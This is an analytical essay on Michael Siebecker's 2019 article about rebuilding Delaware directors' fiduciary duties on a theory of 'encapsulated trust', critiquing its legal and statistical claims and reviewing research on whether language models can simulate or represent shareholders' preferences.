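# Michael R. Siebecker's "Making Corporations More Humane Through Artificial Intelligence"

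## What does the article argue, and which legal problem does it start from?

Michael R. Siebecker's *Making Corporations More Humane Through Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is a law review article about what company directors owe shareholders in an age of AI. Siebecker, a professor at the University of Denver's Sturm College of Law, published it in *The Journal of Corporation Law* (volume 45, pages 95–148). He thinks AI could help managers learn what shareholders and other people affected by a company care about, and then act on it. But he thinks this will happen only if courts first rebuild directors' legal duties on a specific philosophical account of trust.

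Siebecker uses "humane" in a fairly narrow sense, for decisions that are attentive to the interests of shareholders, stakeholders (employees, customers, creditors and others whom a company affects) and the community around the company. He does not expect software to feel compassion. He argues that AI can help indirectly, by taking over much of the routine work of compliance and governance so that managers spend less time reacting to crises and have more attention for the company's goals and values.

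Siebecker developed the trust half of his argument before the AI half. He set out his account of trust in *Trust & Transparency* (2009) and extended it in two later papers: *A New Discourse Theory of the Firm After Citizens United* (2010), written after the US Supreme Court gave corporations broad rights of political speech, and *Bridging Troubled Waters* (2014), on managers' indifference to what shareholders want. In all three, he argues that companies cannot be governed well without what he calls corporate discourse, which is continuing, open, two-way communication between managers and the people a company serves or affects. In the 2019 article, he summarizes his account of trust and applies it to AI.

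By then the idea had some powerful sympathisers. Early in 2019 the corporate law firm Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz published a white paper urging companies and investors to adopt a "New Paradigm", in which companies, shareholders and other stakeholders would voluntarily work together to pursue sustainable long-term value. One of its three pillars was engagement, which the firm described as "dialogue, not dictates from either side". In August the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, published a letter with nearly 200 signatures that committed companies to look beyond shareholder wealth and promote the interests of employees, suppliers, customers and the environment.

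Siebecker stretches the white paper when he takes it as professional acknowledgement that fiduciary duties need rethinking. In the passage he cites, Wachtell Lipton wrote that following the New Paradigm is consistent with the duties boards already have. The firm was telling directors that the law allows them to talk to shareholders and stakeholders. Siebecker wants the law to require it, a change proposed in neither the white paper nor the Roundtable letter.

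### The duties directors have now

Shareholders own a corporation's stock but do not run the business. They elect a board of directors, which sets long-term strategy, hires and fires the top executives, and approves major decisions such as mergers. Because directors manage the business for others, they owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act for someone else's benefit. Siebecker concentrates on the law of Delaware, where most US public companies are incorporated.

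Directors have two main duties, which Lori Will (2026), a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, sums up in her speech *Back to Basics* as "Be faithful. Be informed." The duty of loyalty requires directors to put the corporation and its shareholders ahead of themselves, so they may not, for example, push through an unfair deal from which they personally profit. They also may not break the law to make money for the company. The duty of care concerns how directors reach decisions. According to the State of Delaware's guide *The Delaware Way*, courts look at how much time directors had, what information they reviewed, how critically they read it and whether they sought expert advice.

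In practice, courts enforce the duty of care lightly. Suppose a board pays two billion dollars for a rival that turns out to be nearly worthless. Shareholders who sue cannot win by showing that the price was foolish. Under the business judgment rule, the court presumes that the directors met their duties unless there was fraud, illegality, a conflict of interest or gross negligence. Gross negligence is much harder to prove than an ordinary mistake. The State of Delaware describes it as a drastic departure from how a careful fiduciary would be expected to act.

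The usual defence of the rule is that business consists of bets, some of which fail. Will argues that if every failed bet brought a lawsuit, directors would stop taking risks, and judges with no business training would second-guess them in hindsight. The law firm Kennedys notes in *Reinforcing the shield* that Delaware's Senate Bill 21 recently made the rule's protection more widely available.

Delaware law also protects directors in a way Siebecker does not discuss. It lets a company's charter free directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care, though not of the duty of loyalty. At a company with such a charter, shareholders could prove gross negligence and still collect nothing from the directors. This is a problem for Siebecker, whose main legal argument is that ignoring shareholders' real preferences will come to look grossly negligent.

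The oversight duty covers a different situation, in which the board made no decision and something went wrong lower in the company. It comes from Chancellor William Allen's 1996 opinion in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*. Caremark was a health care company with about 7,000 employees and ninety branches. It had paid doctors under consulting and research contracts, and some of those doctors sent it patients whose treatment the government paid for. Prosecutors treated such payments as illegal kickbacks. The company pleaded guilty to one count of mail fraud and paid a total of roughly $250 million. Shareholders sued the directors on the company's behalf for failing to supervise its staff.

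In 1963, the Delaware Supreme Court had said that directors need not run a "corporate system of espionage" when they have no cause for suspicion. Allen read that ruling narrowly and said that directors must try in good faith to ensure the company has a system for gathering and reporting information, including information about compliance with the law. But they are liable only for a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, such as an "utter failure to attempt" to set up a reasonable system. Allen admitted that this test was "quite high" but argued that a harsher one would deter capable people from serving on boards. Caremark's directors had audits, written policies and an ethics hotline in place, and he called the claims against them "extremely weak".

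In his main text, Siebecker describes *Caremark* as a Delaware Supreme Court decision that cleared the directors. As he correctly notes in a footnote, it was a decision of the Court of Chancery, a trial court, and Allen was approving a settlement without a trial. The error matters little because the Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's standard ten years later, in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). In *Stone*, shareholders of a bank, AmSouth Bancorporation, sued fifteen present and former directors over violations of federal money-laundering rules, and lost. The court recognised that directors are also liable if they set up a reporting system and then consciously ignore it. Siebecker calls this the "red flag" exception.

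Allen had treated oversight as part of the duty of care. In *Stone*, the Delaware Supreme Court instead tied it to good faith, which it treated as a "subsidiary element" of loyalty, according to the law firm Morris James. Charter clauses cannot excuse disloyalty, so directors who fail at oversight can owe damages. But shareholders must first prove bad faith, which the court has described as "qualitatively more culpable than gross negligence" in a passage that the law firm Potter Anderson quotes.

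### Siebecker's complaint

Siebecker thinks these rules require almost nothing of directors. He calls the business judgment rule "feckless" and says the oversight cases let directors satisfy their duties while crime continues inside the company. He mainly objects that managers can escape liability "simply by assuming that all rational shareholders wish to maximize wealth", and to maximise it soon. A board can then run the company on that assumption without asking its shareholders what they want. He repeated the point years later in a profile for his university, Nika Anschuetz's *How a DU Expert Is Tackling AI and Corporate Power*, saying that the law gives managers "unbelievable leeway".

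This seems right as a description of what the law permits, since nothing in Will's account of the duties, or in the state's, requires a board to find out what its shareholders value. It is less fair as a description of the aim the law sets for directors. Will describes that aim as "long-term, sustainable value" for shareholders, and counts freedom from short-term market pressure among the benefits of the business judgment rule. The rule protects boards equally whether they plan for the next quarter or for decades ahead. Siebecker's support for the charge is also thin. His footnote cites a paper by US SIF, a sustainable-investment group, on chief executives' incentive to raise the share price during their tenure, but no case in which a court accepted the assumption as a defence.

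Will and Siebecker disagree about what a shareholder's interests are. Will thinks they are financial. In his view, employees, customers and the environment can be "a means, but not an end", so a board may treat workers well because doing so will eventually benefit shareholders, but not simply because workers matter. Siebecker argues that many shareholders themselves care about workers or the environment, so a director who is loyal to those shareholders has to care too. He does not argue that directors should serve stakeholders instead of shareholders. His argument works only if "interests" covers whatever shareholders actually want, not just the value of their shares.

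Will has a serious objection to any widening of directors' aims. She argues that a board that can defend every decision by pointing to some competing interest "becomes accountable to no one". She is objecting to stakeholder claims in general, and her objection is somewhat weaker against Siebecker's version than against most, because his directors would have to produce evidence that they had tried to learn what their shareholders want. A court could check whether they had tried, but it would be harder to check whether they had given the answers any real weight.

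### The argument in five steps

Siebecker does not number his steps, but the argument comes apart into five.

1. **Present duties rest on no clear idea of trust.** Fiduciary duties grew out of the law of agency, under which one person acts on another's behalf, and they are supposed to express trust. Yet judges and scholars have never settled on what trust is, which leaves the duties vague. Some critics conclude that statutes or contracts should do the work instead. Siebecker would keep the duties and define the trust, using an account he adapts from the philosopher Russell Hardin and calls encapsulated trust: I trust you when I can rationally expect you to take my interests into account because you have reason to.

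2. **Real shareholders hold moral and social interests.** They want returns, but many also care about the environment, fair labour practices or business ethics. Siebecker's main evidence is the scale of socially responsible investing. By his figures, owners and managers of more than $86 trillion in assets had signed the United Nations Principles for Responsible Investment by 2019.

3. **Trust requires managers to find out those interests and weigh them.** If shareholders' wishes vary, a board cannot know them by assumption. It has to ask, and keep asking. It does not have to obey, and Siebecker is explicit that he is not proposing to run companies by shareholder vote.

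4. **AI makes this cheaper and more accurate.** Tools that analyse what investors and customers say could tell a board far more about their preferences than it could learn unaided. Once such tools are common, Siebecker argues, a board that makes no effort to identify shareholders' interests will look grossly negligent and lose the protection of the business judgment rule.

5. **Duties rebuilt on trust would therefore steer AI towards good uses.** Managers who must show that they took real preferences into account have a reason to buy and develop tools for listening. Siebecker expects the same duty to push them towards AI that detects wrongdoing inside the company, and towards giving moral concerns a place in board decisions.

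Siebecker's claims about AI and about the law depend on each other. A duty to keep track of the wishes of thousands of shareholders would be slow and expensive to fulfill without good tools. But the tools could make things worse without the duty, because software that reveals what investors care about also shows managers how to manipulate them. Siebecker says present fiduciary law would not penalize managers for doing so, though he acknowledges elsewhere that securities law punishes fraud. The two claims also need very different kinds of evidence. Surveys and trading data can test what shareholders value, and trials can test what the software does, but whether directors' duties should rest on Hardin's idea of trust is a question for philosophers and ultimately for judges.

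Siebecker wants courts to apply encapsulated trust without a new statute, because he thinks legislation quickly becomes outdated when technology moves fast. He thinks courts could do this "without much change to existing corporate doctrines", but he may underestimate the difficulty. At the same journal's symposium in September 2025, Will said the answer to today's governance problems "is not to reinvent Delaware law", and she complained that the theories on which shareholders can sue directors had already grown too broad.

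Siebecker's argument has two other limits. He does not predict which AI technologies will make corporations more humane, so the failure of any one product would not refute him, but his forecast is also hard to test. The article opens with Vital, an algorithm that a Hong Kong venture capital firm treated as a board observer, but Siebecker's proposal does not give software its own board seat. AI would inform human directors, who would still make the decisions and be accountable for them.

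## What would directors owe under encapsulated trust?

Siebecker uses six tenets of encapsulated trust to derive what a court could demand of directors. His concept of trust differs from Hardin's on a point that matters for company boards.

### The six tenets

He starts from agency, in which an agent accepts authority from someone else and acts on that person's behalf and for their benefit. I can trust you only if I can expect you to do the same for me. Trust also has three parts, since one person trusts another to do a particular thing. In Hardin's example, I may trust you to repay me for a cup of coffee but not to repay a loan of thousands of dollars towards a house. Similarly, a shareholder could trust a board to price its products sensibly but not trust it with political donations.

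The third tenet concerns motives. Siebecker is confident that *The Washington Post* will publish a paper every day, but he would not call this trust unless he had reason to think the *Post* did it with his interests in mind. The expectation must also be rational. If my brother promised our dying mother that he would look after me but regularly breaks such promises, I cannot trust him to do it.

The truster's interests need not be rational, and the truster need not have stated them. Siebecker's example is three friends on holiday in Moscow. John plans the last day and asks what the others would like to do. Michael wants to see the State Tretyakov Gallery, and Adrienne wants a market or a botanical garden. John takes them to the Novodevichy Cemetery. Michael complains, but the cemetery has gardens and monuments to famous artists, there are markets nearby, and John has planned good outings before.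 Michael can trust John without getting what he asked for, because he has good reason to think John had his interests in mind.

Trust does not require friendship either. Siebecker imagines a philosophy class of 500 students whose professor gets a raise only if the students rate the statement "The professor makes the class entertaining" at least 4.5 out of 5 on average. A student who has never met the professor can still expect the professor to try to entertain the class. In a second version, the raise depends on how other faculty members score the professor on challenging students to improve themselves and the world. He thinks students can trust the professor here too, even if they don't know which teaching methods would challenge them.

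Finally, both sides need competence. I cannot trust my brother as a lifeguard if he cannot swim, however much he loves my children. The person who trusts must also be able to judge the other's motives, and keep judging them as circumstances change. Siebecker adds this tenet partly because courts often accept any conceivable reason as "rational". Competence comes in degrees, so a court can use it as a more demanding test.

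### How much of this is Hardin's?

Hardin gives the trusted person a more specific motive. In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), as quoted by the research project InterPARES Trust, he writes, "You value the continuation of our relationship". The trusted person takes the other's interests seriously because they would lose something if the other walked away. This fits a shopkeeper and a regular customer, but it fits a large company less well, because a shareholder who sells hands the shares to someone else, and the directors may never notice.

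Siebecker argues that shareholders can rationally expect directors to consider their interests if courts punish directors who ignore those interests. He thinks this is compatible with encapsulated trust, though his footnote cites a passage in Hardin as possible contrary authority. Hardin also had doubts about trust in distant institutions. In *Trust without knowledge?*, a reply to Hardin's paper on government, Möllering (2013) agrees that trust in government may be overrated but thinks calling it impossible or unnecessary goes too far.

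Siebecker's appeal to incentives also makes it hard to tell trust from ordinary reliance. A newspaper that stopped publishing would lose its subscribers, so it has much the same incentive to serve its readers as the professor has to serve the class. If that incentive is enough for students to trust the professor, I don't see why it isn't enough for subscribers to trust the newspaper.

Philosophers have raised a similar objection against Hardin, that his account describes reliability rather than trustworthiness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* gives the example of a sexist employer who treats his female employees reasonably well only because he wants to keep them around to fantasise about. He seems to pass Hardin's test, because he takes most of their interests into account to preserve the relationship. But the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew his motive.

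Siebecker's best reply is that reliability is enough for corporate law. A shareholder needs a board that takes her interests into account, and it matters little whether it does so out of affection or fear of a lawsuit. I think that is right, but it weakens his claim to have found the philosophical foundation that fiduciary duties lack, because a legislature could write a duty to consult shareholders without any theory of trust.

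### The duty itself

If shareholders challenged a decision, directors would need some evidence that they had competently tried to learn and weigh shareholders' actual preferences. Siebecker calls this a process-based standard. He illustrates its limits with a boy in Manhattan who asks his parents for a real shotgun for his eleventh birthday and gets a Nerf football. The boy can still trust his parents, who have shown that they love him and act for his good.

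Parents and travel planners are awkward models for a board, though. The boy's parents overrule him because they know better, and John overrules his friends because he knows them well. Siebecker complains that boards already claim to know what shareholders want. If latent interests count, a board could survey its shareholders, learn that most of them want cleaner factories, and conclude that their deeper interest lies in higher returns. Siebecker could answer that the board would need evidence for that conclusion too. He does not say how much, and the amount required would probably decide most of the hard cases.

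A hypothetical clothing company has 100 million shares trading at $40, so it is worth $4 billion. It earns $200 million a year. Its suppliers employ 50,000 people, and raising each worker's pay by $600 a year would cost the company $30 million. Managers expect to recover $10 million of this through lower staff turnover and fewer faulty garments, so the net cost is $20 million a year, or 20 cents a share. Since the shares trade at 20 times earnings, the price would fall by about $4.

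Suppose the holders of 55 million shares favour the raise, even at this price, and the holders of 45 million oppose it. The board could handle the decision in several ways.

| What the board does | Business judgment rule | Encapsulated trust |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses the raise without asking shareholders | Protected | Breach |
| Grants the raise without asking, citing long-term value | Protected | Breach |
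| Asks, weighs the answers and refuses | Protected | Protected |
| Asks, weighs the answers and grants the raise | Protected if it can cite long-term value | Protected |

A board could breach Siebecker's duty by being generous as well as by being stingy. A chief executive who raised wages out of personal conviction, without checking whether shareholders agreed, would be in breach. The duty also differs from Delaware law as Will describes it, under which workers' welfare can only be a means to shareholder value. A board might grant a raise and admit that it will never pay for itself, but say that shareholders wanted it anyway. That board would meet Siebecker's duty but would have trouble defending its decision under Will's account of Delaware law.

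Asking shareholders still doesn't settle what the board should do. Suppose a vote favours the raise by 55 to 45. The supporters would give up an average of $6 a share to see the workers paid more, while the opponents would give up nothing. The raise is therefore worth $330 million to the supporters, who hold 55 million shares, but it costs shareholders $400 million in total. The board would grant the raise if it followed the majority, but refuse it if it compared the raise's total value to shareholders with its cost. Siebecker's standard permits either decision because it concerns how directors decide, not what they choose.

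He does mention a business reason to pay overseas workers a living wage, that they may become customers. But this company would gain little from that. If the workers spent 5 percent of their raise on its clothes, its sales would rise by $1.5 million, while the raise would cost $30 million.

### Disclosure, compliance tools and new kinds of directors

Siebecker applies the duty to more than surveys. Under the duty of loyalty, he would have companies disclose more about their social and environmental record and their political activities. Shareholders cannot judge whether managers are serving them if managers can secretly spend company money on their own political causes. He also worries about greenwashing, where a company exaggerates its environmental virtues. He argues that after *Citizens United*, companies can mix a little political content into commercial statements and so put them beyond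 regulation. Requiring more disclosure follows quite naturally from his tenets, since shareholders need information to judge directors' motives competently.

For the oversight duty, Siebecker proposes that boards at least compare the costs and benefits of available AI compliance tools. A board could turn down a tool whose value was unproven, but he suggests that refusing one whose predicted value exceeded its cost would look like an "utter failure" of judgment. Such a refusal would not fail Allen's test, because a company with auditors and a working hotline has attempted oversight, even if better software exists. A cost-benefit review may well be sensible, but courts would have to change the oversight standard to require it.

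Siebecker also expects the people on boards to change. By his figures, white men in their mid-sixties held about 70 percent of board seats at Fortune 500 companies, and directors often served for more than ten years. He links such uniformity to poor decisions and missed risks, though he concedes in a footnote that one study he cites casts doubt on the link to financial performance. The new qualities he describes nearly all concern technology: comfort with data, a habit of looking ahead and ease with constant change. He gives no comparable argument for why encapsulated trust would bring in more women or people from minorities. He could have based one on competence, since a board of similar people may misread the wishes of shareholders unlike themselves.

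### Would ignoring shareholders be grossly negligent?

Siebecker thinks his prediction about gross negligence will "almost certainly" come true. It needs roughly these premises:

1. Directors must gather the important information reasonably available to them before they decide.
2. Shareholders' moral and social preferences are important information.
3. AI makes those preferences cheap to discover.
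4. A board that ignores important information when it is cheap to get departs so far from ordinary care that it is grossly negligent.

The main difficulty is the claim that moral preferences are important information. AI can make information easier to obtain without making it relevant. Software could also tell a board which football teams its shareholders support, but no court would fault directors for not asking. Under present law, preferences clearly matter when they affect the company's value. A clothing brand that advertises its ethics would be foolish not to know whether customers and investors believe it. For preferences to matter apart from their effect on value, a court would already have to accept Siebecker's view of what shareholders' interests are, and the spread of AI does not establish that view.

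Siebecker does offer a financial reason, arguing that if companies ignore investors' and customers' social preferences, people will stop paying extra for responsible conduct and the market for it will collapse. But in the mechanism he describes, people stop paying because deception leaves them unable to tell honest companies from greenwashers. A board that openly pursues profit and never surveys anyone deceives nobody. Even if its indifference did some damage to the wider market, most of the damage would fall on other companies, to which its directors owe no duty.

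The charter waiver creates a further problem. Delaware's legislature allowed it after *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, in which the state's supreme court held directors personally liable for gross negligence. Berry, in an article on the statute, attributes the law to a shrinking pool of qualified directors after that decision. He writes that the courts have been clear that the waiver covers gross negligence but had left unclear whether it covers recklessness. According to H2O's *DGCL § 102(b)(7) Exculpation* (2024), part of an open legal casebook, most public companies have adopted a waiver, and claims for breach of the duty of care have fallen drastically. The waiver can also end a lawsuit at the outset. LexPlug's *Malpiede v. Townson* recounts that the court dismissed a damages claim on the pleadings because only a breach of care remained and the company's charter had a waiver.

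Even with a waiver, directors remain under some pressure to consult shareholders. The National Law Review's *Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Section 102(b)(7)* notes that a waiver of damages does not stop a court from issuing an injunction, so a judge might order a board to consult shareholders before acting. Senior officers are more exposed than directors. *Closing Delaware's Liability Donut Hole* (2023) explains that companies have been able to extend the waiver to officers since August 2022, but only for direct suits, which shareholders bring over harm to themselves, and not for derivative suits, which they bring on the company's behalf.

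In the clothing company's case, a derivative suit would be difficult anyway. The board saved the company $20 million a year by refusing the raise, so it is hard to say what the company lost. The shareholders lost something they cared about, but if a court treated that as harm to them personally, their suit would be direct and the waiver could protect the officers as well.

Siebecker might do better to base his argument on the duty of loyalty, which a charter cannot waive. Most of his tenets are about motive, and he accuses boards of "knowingly embracing a false assumption" about shareholders, which sounds more like bad faith than carelessness. But shareholders would then have to prove what directors knew, and a board that had never asked could truthfully say it did not know.

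### Do shareholders have these preferences?

Siebecker says that the "$89 trillion CSR market" (CSR is corporate social responsibility) convincingly establishes that a vast number of investors weigh social and ethical concerns when they buy stock. The figure, from the 2018 report of the UN-backed Principles for Responsible Investment, is the total assets of the investors and fund managers who had signed the principles. The $86 trillion he uses elsewhere is the same kind of total, from the 2019 report. Neither figure measures a CSR market, because when a large fund manager signs, the total includes its ordinary funds too, whether or not the clients have any moral aims.

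Siebecker also puts the value of all the world's public companies in 2018 at somewhat over $87 trillion. If $89 trillion had gone into shares on moral grounds, moral investors would have owned the entire world stock market.

His better figure is $11.6 trillion, the amount of money in the United States that followed at least one socially responsible investing strategy in 2018, according to US SIF. But an investor can avoid coal companies because coal is harmful or because she expects them to lose money, and the total includes both. Siebecker's "business case" makes these motives harder to separate. He cites studies in which responsible companies perform better financially, along with some that find no substantial link. The better responsible companies perform, the less we can infer about investors' morals from the companies' popularity, since a purely selfish investor would buy them too.

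Stronger evidence would show investors giving something up, such as by accepting a lower expected return for a social aim, keeping their money in sustainable funds after those funds had lagged, or voting for a social proposal that they expected to reduce profits. Siebecker offers little such evidence. He quotes, in a footnote, a Manhattan Institute finding that half of the shareholder proposals submitted in 2016 concerned social or policy matters. But an investor with a fairly small stake can submit a proposal, so the finding is evidence of what some shareholders want to discuss, not of how many agree with them.

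The duty to ask could be justified without the big numbers, because a board has a reason to ask even if it is only unsure whether most of its shareholders are idealists. The clothing company's board would be unsure until it had the answers. Siebecker's prediction of gross negligence is harder to defend without the numbers, because he justifies it by the danger to a market of $89 trillion.

### Whose interests, and which ones?

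For most of the article, stakeholders' interests, which Siebecker calls "ancillary", matter only because shareholders care about them. When he turns to democracy, he goes further and writes of taking into account the views of everyone affected by a company's activities, so that people keep some say in decisions that shape their lives.

These are very different promises to a garment worker. If her claim depends on shareholders' sympathy, she could lose it when sympathetic shareholders sell to indifferent ones, even though her job hasn't changed. If she has a claim of her own, directors have to balance her interests against those of shareholders, and they face Will's objection that a board accountable to many groups is accountable to none. On the best reading of Siebecker, only the shareholder-based duty is law, and the democratic benefit is a side effect he hopes for. His wording allows this,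 since the passage about everyone affected begins with "if". But then the public gets a voice only on matters that shareholders care about, which is a weak remedy for the corporate domination he fears.

Siebecker's treatment of pandering, which means satisfying people's immediate preferences while ignoring long-term harm, raises a similar problem. In his example, Amazon kept selling its facial recognition software after reports of racial bias, while Google, he writes, halted sales of its own. But according to his footnote, Google chose not to offer a general-purpose facial recognition service until it had worked through the policy questions. Holding back a product is easier than giving up existing revenue.

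It is unclear from Siebecker's paper whether encapsulated trust would have stopped Amazon. He first says that the duty specifies "precious little" about the content of shareholders' interests, which suggests a board could pander if its shareholders wanted it to. He then says that sustainability is at the core of encapsulated trust, and that directors must therefore consider the common good and the long-term health of society.

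Hardin's definition suggests a way to reconcile the two claims. If trust depends on both sides valuing a continuing relationship, then directors have a reason to protect what the relationship needs to continue, regardless of what shareholders prefer. Sustainability would then be a condition of trust rather than one more preference for the board to weigh. I think this works for fraud or reckless borrowing, which could destroy a company. It does not cover facial recognition. Amazon could sell biased software to the police for years and keep good relations with its shareholders, because the harm would fall on the people the software misidentified. To rule out those sales, Siebecker would have to say that directors owe something to those people whether or not shareholders care, and his duty would no longer be neutral. He instead requires directors to consider such questions and says he does not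 mean to answer them, so an Amazon board that thought hard about the harm and kept selling could still have met its duty.

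## Can AI do what the article expects of it?

Siebecker's proposal would need software that can find out what shareholders care about and detect wrongdoing inside a company, whatever duty the courts adopted. He wrote three years before ChatGPT appeared, and much of his evidence about AI came from consultancies and vendors. PwC predicted that AI could add up to $15.7 trillion to the world economy in 2030. Deloitte expected investment in AI for managing risk to exceed $60 billion by 2025. Solganick & Co, an advisory firm, predicted that companies would handle 85 percent of customer interactions without a human by 2020, the year after the article came out.

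Siebecker describes his survey of the field as "anecdotal" and says he only wants to show that AI matters to business. The forecasts support that, but they are about money, and a company can spend a great deal on software that is bad at working out what a shareholder values.

Siebecker was right that companies would take up AI. He reports that in 2017 fewer than half had adopted or tried it. He credits the figure to MIT Sloan Management Review and the Boston Consulting Group, but his footnote cites an article about a different survey, of 3,000 executives. Anschuetz now puts the share of large corporations using AI at 97 percent. She gives no source, and large corporations are a narrower group than the companies in the older survey, so the two numbers are only a rough guide to growth. Neither number measures what companies use AI for. A retailer with a chatbot for returns would presumably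 count as an adopter, but the prediction about gross negligence depends on boards having common tools for learning what shareholders want.

### Reading shareholders' preferences

In 2019 Siebecker had little evidence that such tools worked. He quotes an investor relations firm's 2018 prediction that machine learning would soon analyse thousands of conference calls and detect changes in investors' tone. He also cites BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, which was searching social media for signs of employees' attitudes. But BlackRock was doing this as an investor to study companies, so the example doesn't show that companies can use AI to study their investors, as Siebecker proposes.

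Language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, have since made the idea more plausible. A board could give one ten thousand letters from shareholders and ask for the main complaints, or ask it to infer from an investor's questions on an earnings call how she feels about the company's emissions. Both uses depend on shareholders having said something. For those who haven't, researchers have tried simulation. They describe a person to the model, ask it a survey question, and record the answer it predicts that person would give. They call a collection of these answers a silicon sample.

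Simulation is tempting because many shareholders are hard to reach. Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* that a large share of private investors own stock through mutual funds, whose managers vote for these investors while knowing little about what they want.

How well a model can simulate a person depends on the information it has about them. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to each of 1,052 US adults for about two hours. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, twice, two weeks apart. The current version of the paper uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for the simulations. The researchers gave the model different amounts of information about each person, withheld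 the answers it had to predict, and compared its predictions with the person's actual answers.

| Basis for the prediction | Share of answers correct |
|---|---|
| Most common answer, ignoring the person | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

A board that knew only its shareholders' demographics would learn almost nothing about individuals by simulating them. If it had interviewed them, it could predict quite a lot, but it would already have asked them for their views. The simulation would add the ability to predict their answers to new questions from the old interviews. Participants received $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. At that rate, paying a random thousand shareholders would cost $60,000, a trivial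 amount for the $4 billion clothing company.

The same study has a more worrying result for Siebecker. Participants played five economic games for real money, including one in which a player decides how much of a sum to share. Interviews and surveys did not help the model predict what people did, and no simulation did clearly better than guessing the average choice. The simulated players were also more inclined than the real ones to choose whatever earned them the most. Siebecker complains that boards assume shareholders only want wealth. A board that relied on simulated shareholders could reintroduce a milder version of that assumption while trying to learn how much money people would give up.

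Models predict totals much better than they predict individuals, and totals may be all a board needs. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested four models on ten questions from the American General Social Survey and sixteen from the World Values Survey, which covers 63 countries in their data. When they asked for the spread of answers directly, the models came close to the real spread on the American questions. But the models badly exaggerated how much groups differ. Americans' political views explain about 1.5 percent of the variation in their confidence in banks, but up to about 67 percent of the variation in the simulated answers. In half of the American cases, the models were wrong about which group felt most strongly about an issue. Larger models stereotyped at least as much as the smallest.

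Newer models seem to handle groups better, though on an easier test. Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, gave Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 the national result for each question and asked how a particular group's answers would differ from it. The models got the direction right 79 to 83 percent of the time, counting no change as half right. A simple statistical model scored 77 percent. Imam sells a competing product, which scored 84 percent, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate Claude's accuracy. But a company using this method would first need the overall result for its own shareholders, which it would have to get by asking them.

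Totals also don't show how views combine. Suppose 60 percent of shareholders want better pay for suppliers' workers and 60 percent want a higher dividend. Anywhere from 20 to 60 percent could want both, and a board planning a compromise would like to know the actual figure. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, studied such combinations. They treated each person's answers to 100 questions as a point in space, measured how far real people were from the nearest simulated person, and divided that by the distance to the nearest other real person. They used the distances for the people hardest to match. A score of 1 means that the simulated people match real people as well as a fresh sample of real people would.

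On the World Values Survey, six models scored between 1.20 and 1.28, where lower is better. A crude generator scored 1.16, even though it drew each answer separately from the real totals, so its "people" had no connected opinions. The comparison is a little unfair to the models because the researchers had fitted the generator to the same people it was supposed to match. Stronger models and longer prompts narrowed the gap. Still, a model that scores worse than random draws has not captured how one person's opinions fit together.

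Simulation is also less accurate for some groups than for others. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) describes work by Tan and colleagues in Singapore, where simulation was much less accurate for Malay respondents aged 35 to 44. In the American study by Park and colleagues, the gap in accuracy between the best-predicted and worst-predicted racial groups was between 1.8 and 3.6 percentage points. This gap was slightly wider with an interview than with demographics alone, even though the interview made predictions better overall. The gap between political groups shrank from 7.9 points to 5.2 when the model had both interviews and surveys. The remaining gap is about the same as the difference in how consistently those groups answer the same questions two weeks apart.

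Language models that simulate people's opinions can leave out unusual ones altogether. In *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025), one method produced more varied answers than ordinary prompting, but it still generated a single viewpoint on half of the questions, whatever the simulated person's demographics.

Siebecker says boards undermine trust when they adopt "an imaginary notion of shareholder interests unsupported by evidence". This concern applies to simulated shareholders, so a board could rely on them only after checking them against real ones. Summaries of real letters are safer, though the people who write to companies may differ from those who don't.

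### Voting on shareholders' behalf

Fund managers have started asking investors what they want, but mostly by having them choose from ready-made voting policies. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street have offered such programmes since as early as 2021, according to Fulay and colleagues. An investor picks a policy, such as one that favours environmental proposals or follows a religious tradition, and the fund votes her share accordingly. Only 2 percent of eligible investors joined Vanguard's pilot. The other 98 percent may well have opinions, but one small investor's vote almost never changes a result, so it isn't worth her time to study the choices.

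Fulay and colleagues propose to give each investor an AI representative. She would answer questions about her values when she joined and update them occasionally. For each proposal, a model would estimate the probability that she would support it, and the fund would weight that probability by her share of the money:

support = v₁p₁ + v₂p₂ + … + vₙpₙ

Here v is an investor's share of the fund and p is the estimated probability that she would vote yes. They have described how to test this against real votes but have not reported a trial.

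Small design choices could decide how a fund votes. Suppose a fund has two investors, one who owns 60 percent of it and has a 30 percent chance of supporting a climate proposal, and another who owns 40 percent and has a 90 percent chance. Support weighted by ownership is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.54, so a fund that follows the majority votes yes. But if the fund first rounds each investor's chance to a yes or no, support drops to 40 percent and it votes no. Fulay and colleagues would allow either method.

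Another suggestion is that the model might one day vote as the investor would if she had time to study the question. But if she objects to a vote, the fund can reply that she would have agreed had she known more, and she has no way to prove otherwise.

Even a system that worked perfectly would cover only matters put to a shareholder vote, and boards make most of their decisions without one.

### Conversation or manipulation?

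Most of these tools count opinions, but Siebecker wants discourse, in which managers and shareholders might change each other's minds. Fulay and colleagues concede that whether AI can simulate the result of a real deliberation is an open question. For real deliberation, they look to investor assemblies, an idea from Zingales and colleagues in which about 150 randomly chosen shareholders would discuss the trade-offs and write guidelines for fund managers.

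The AI interviewer in the study by Park and colleagues may suit Siebecker's purpose better than the simulations it was built to collect data for. It asked people about their lives and opinions and adapted its follow-up questions to their answers. In pilot tests, its transcripts were as useful for prediction as those of trained human interviewers. A company could interview a large sample of its shareholders this way every year. The exchange would still be one-sided, since managers would not have to answer questions. But it would be much closer to a conversation than guessing shareholders' views from their age and party.

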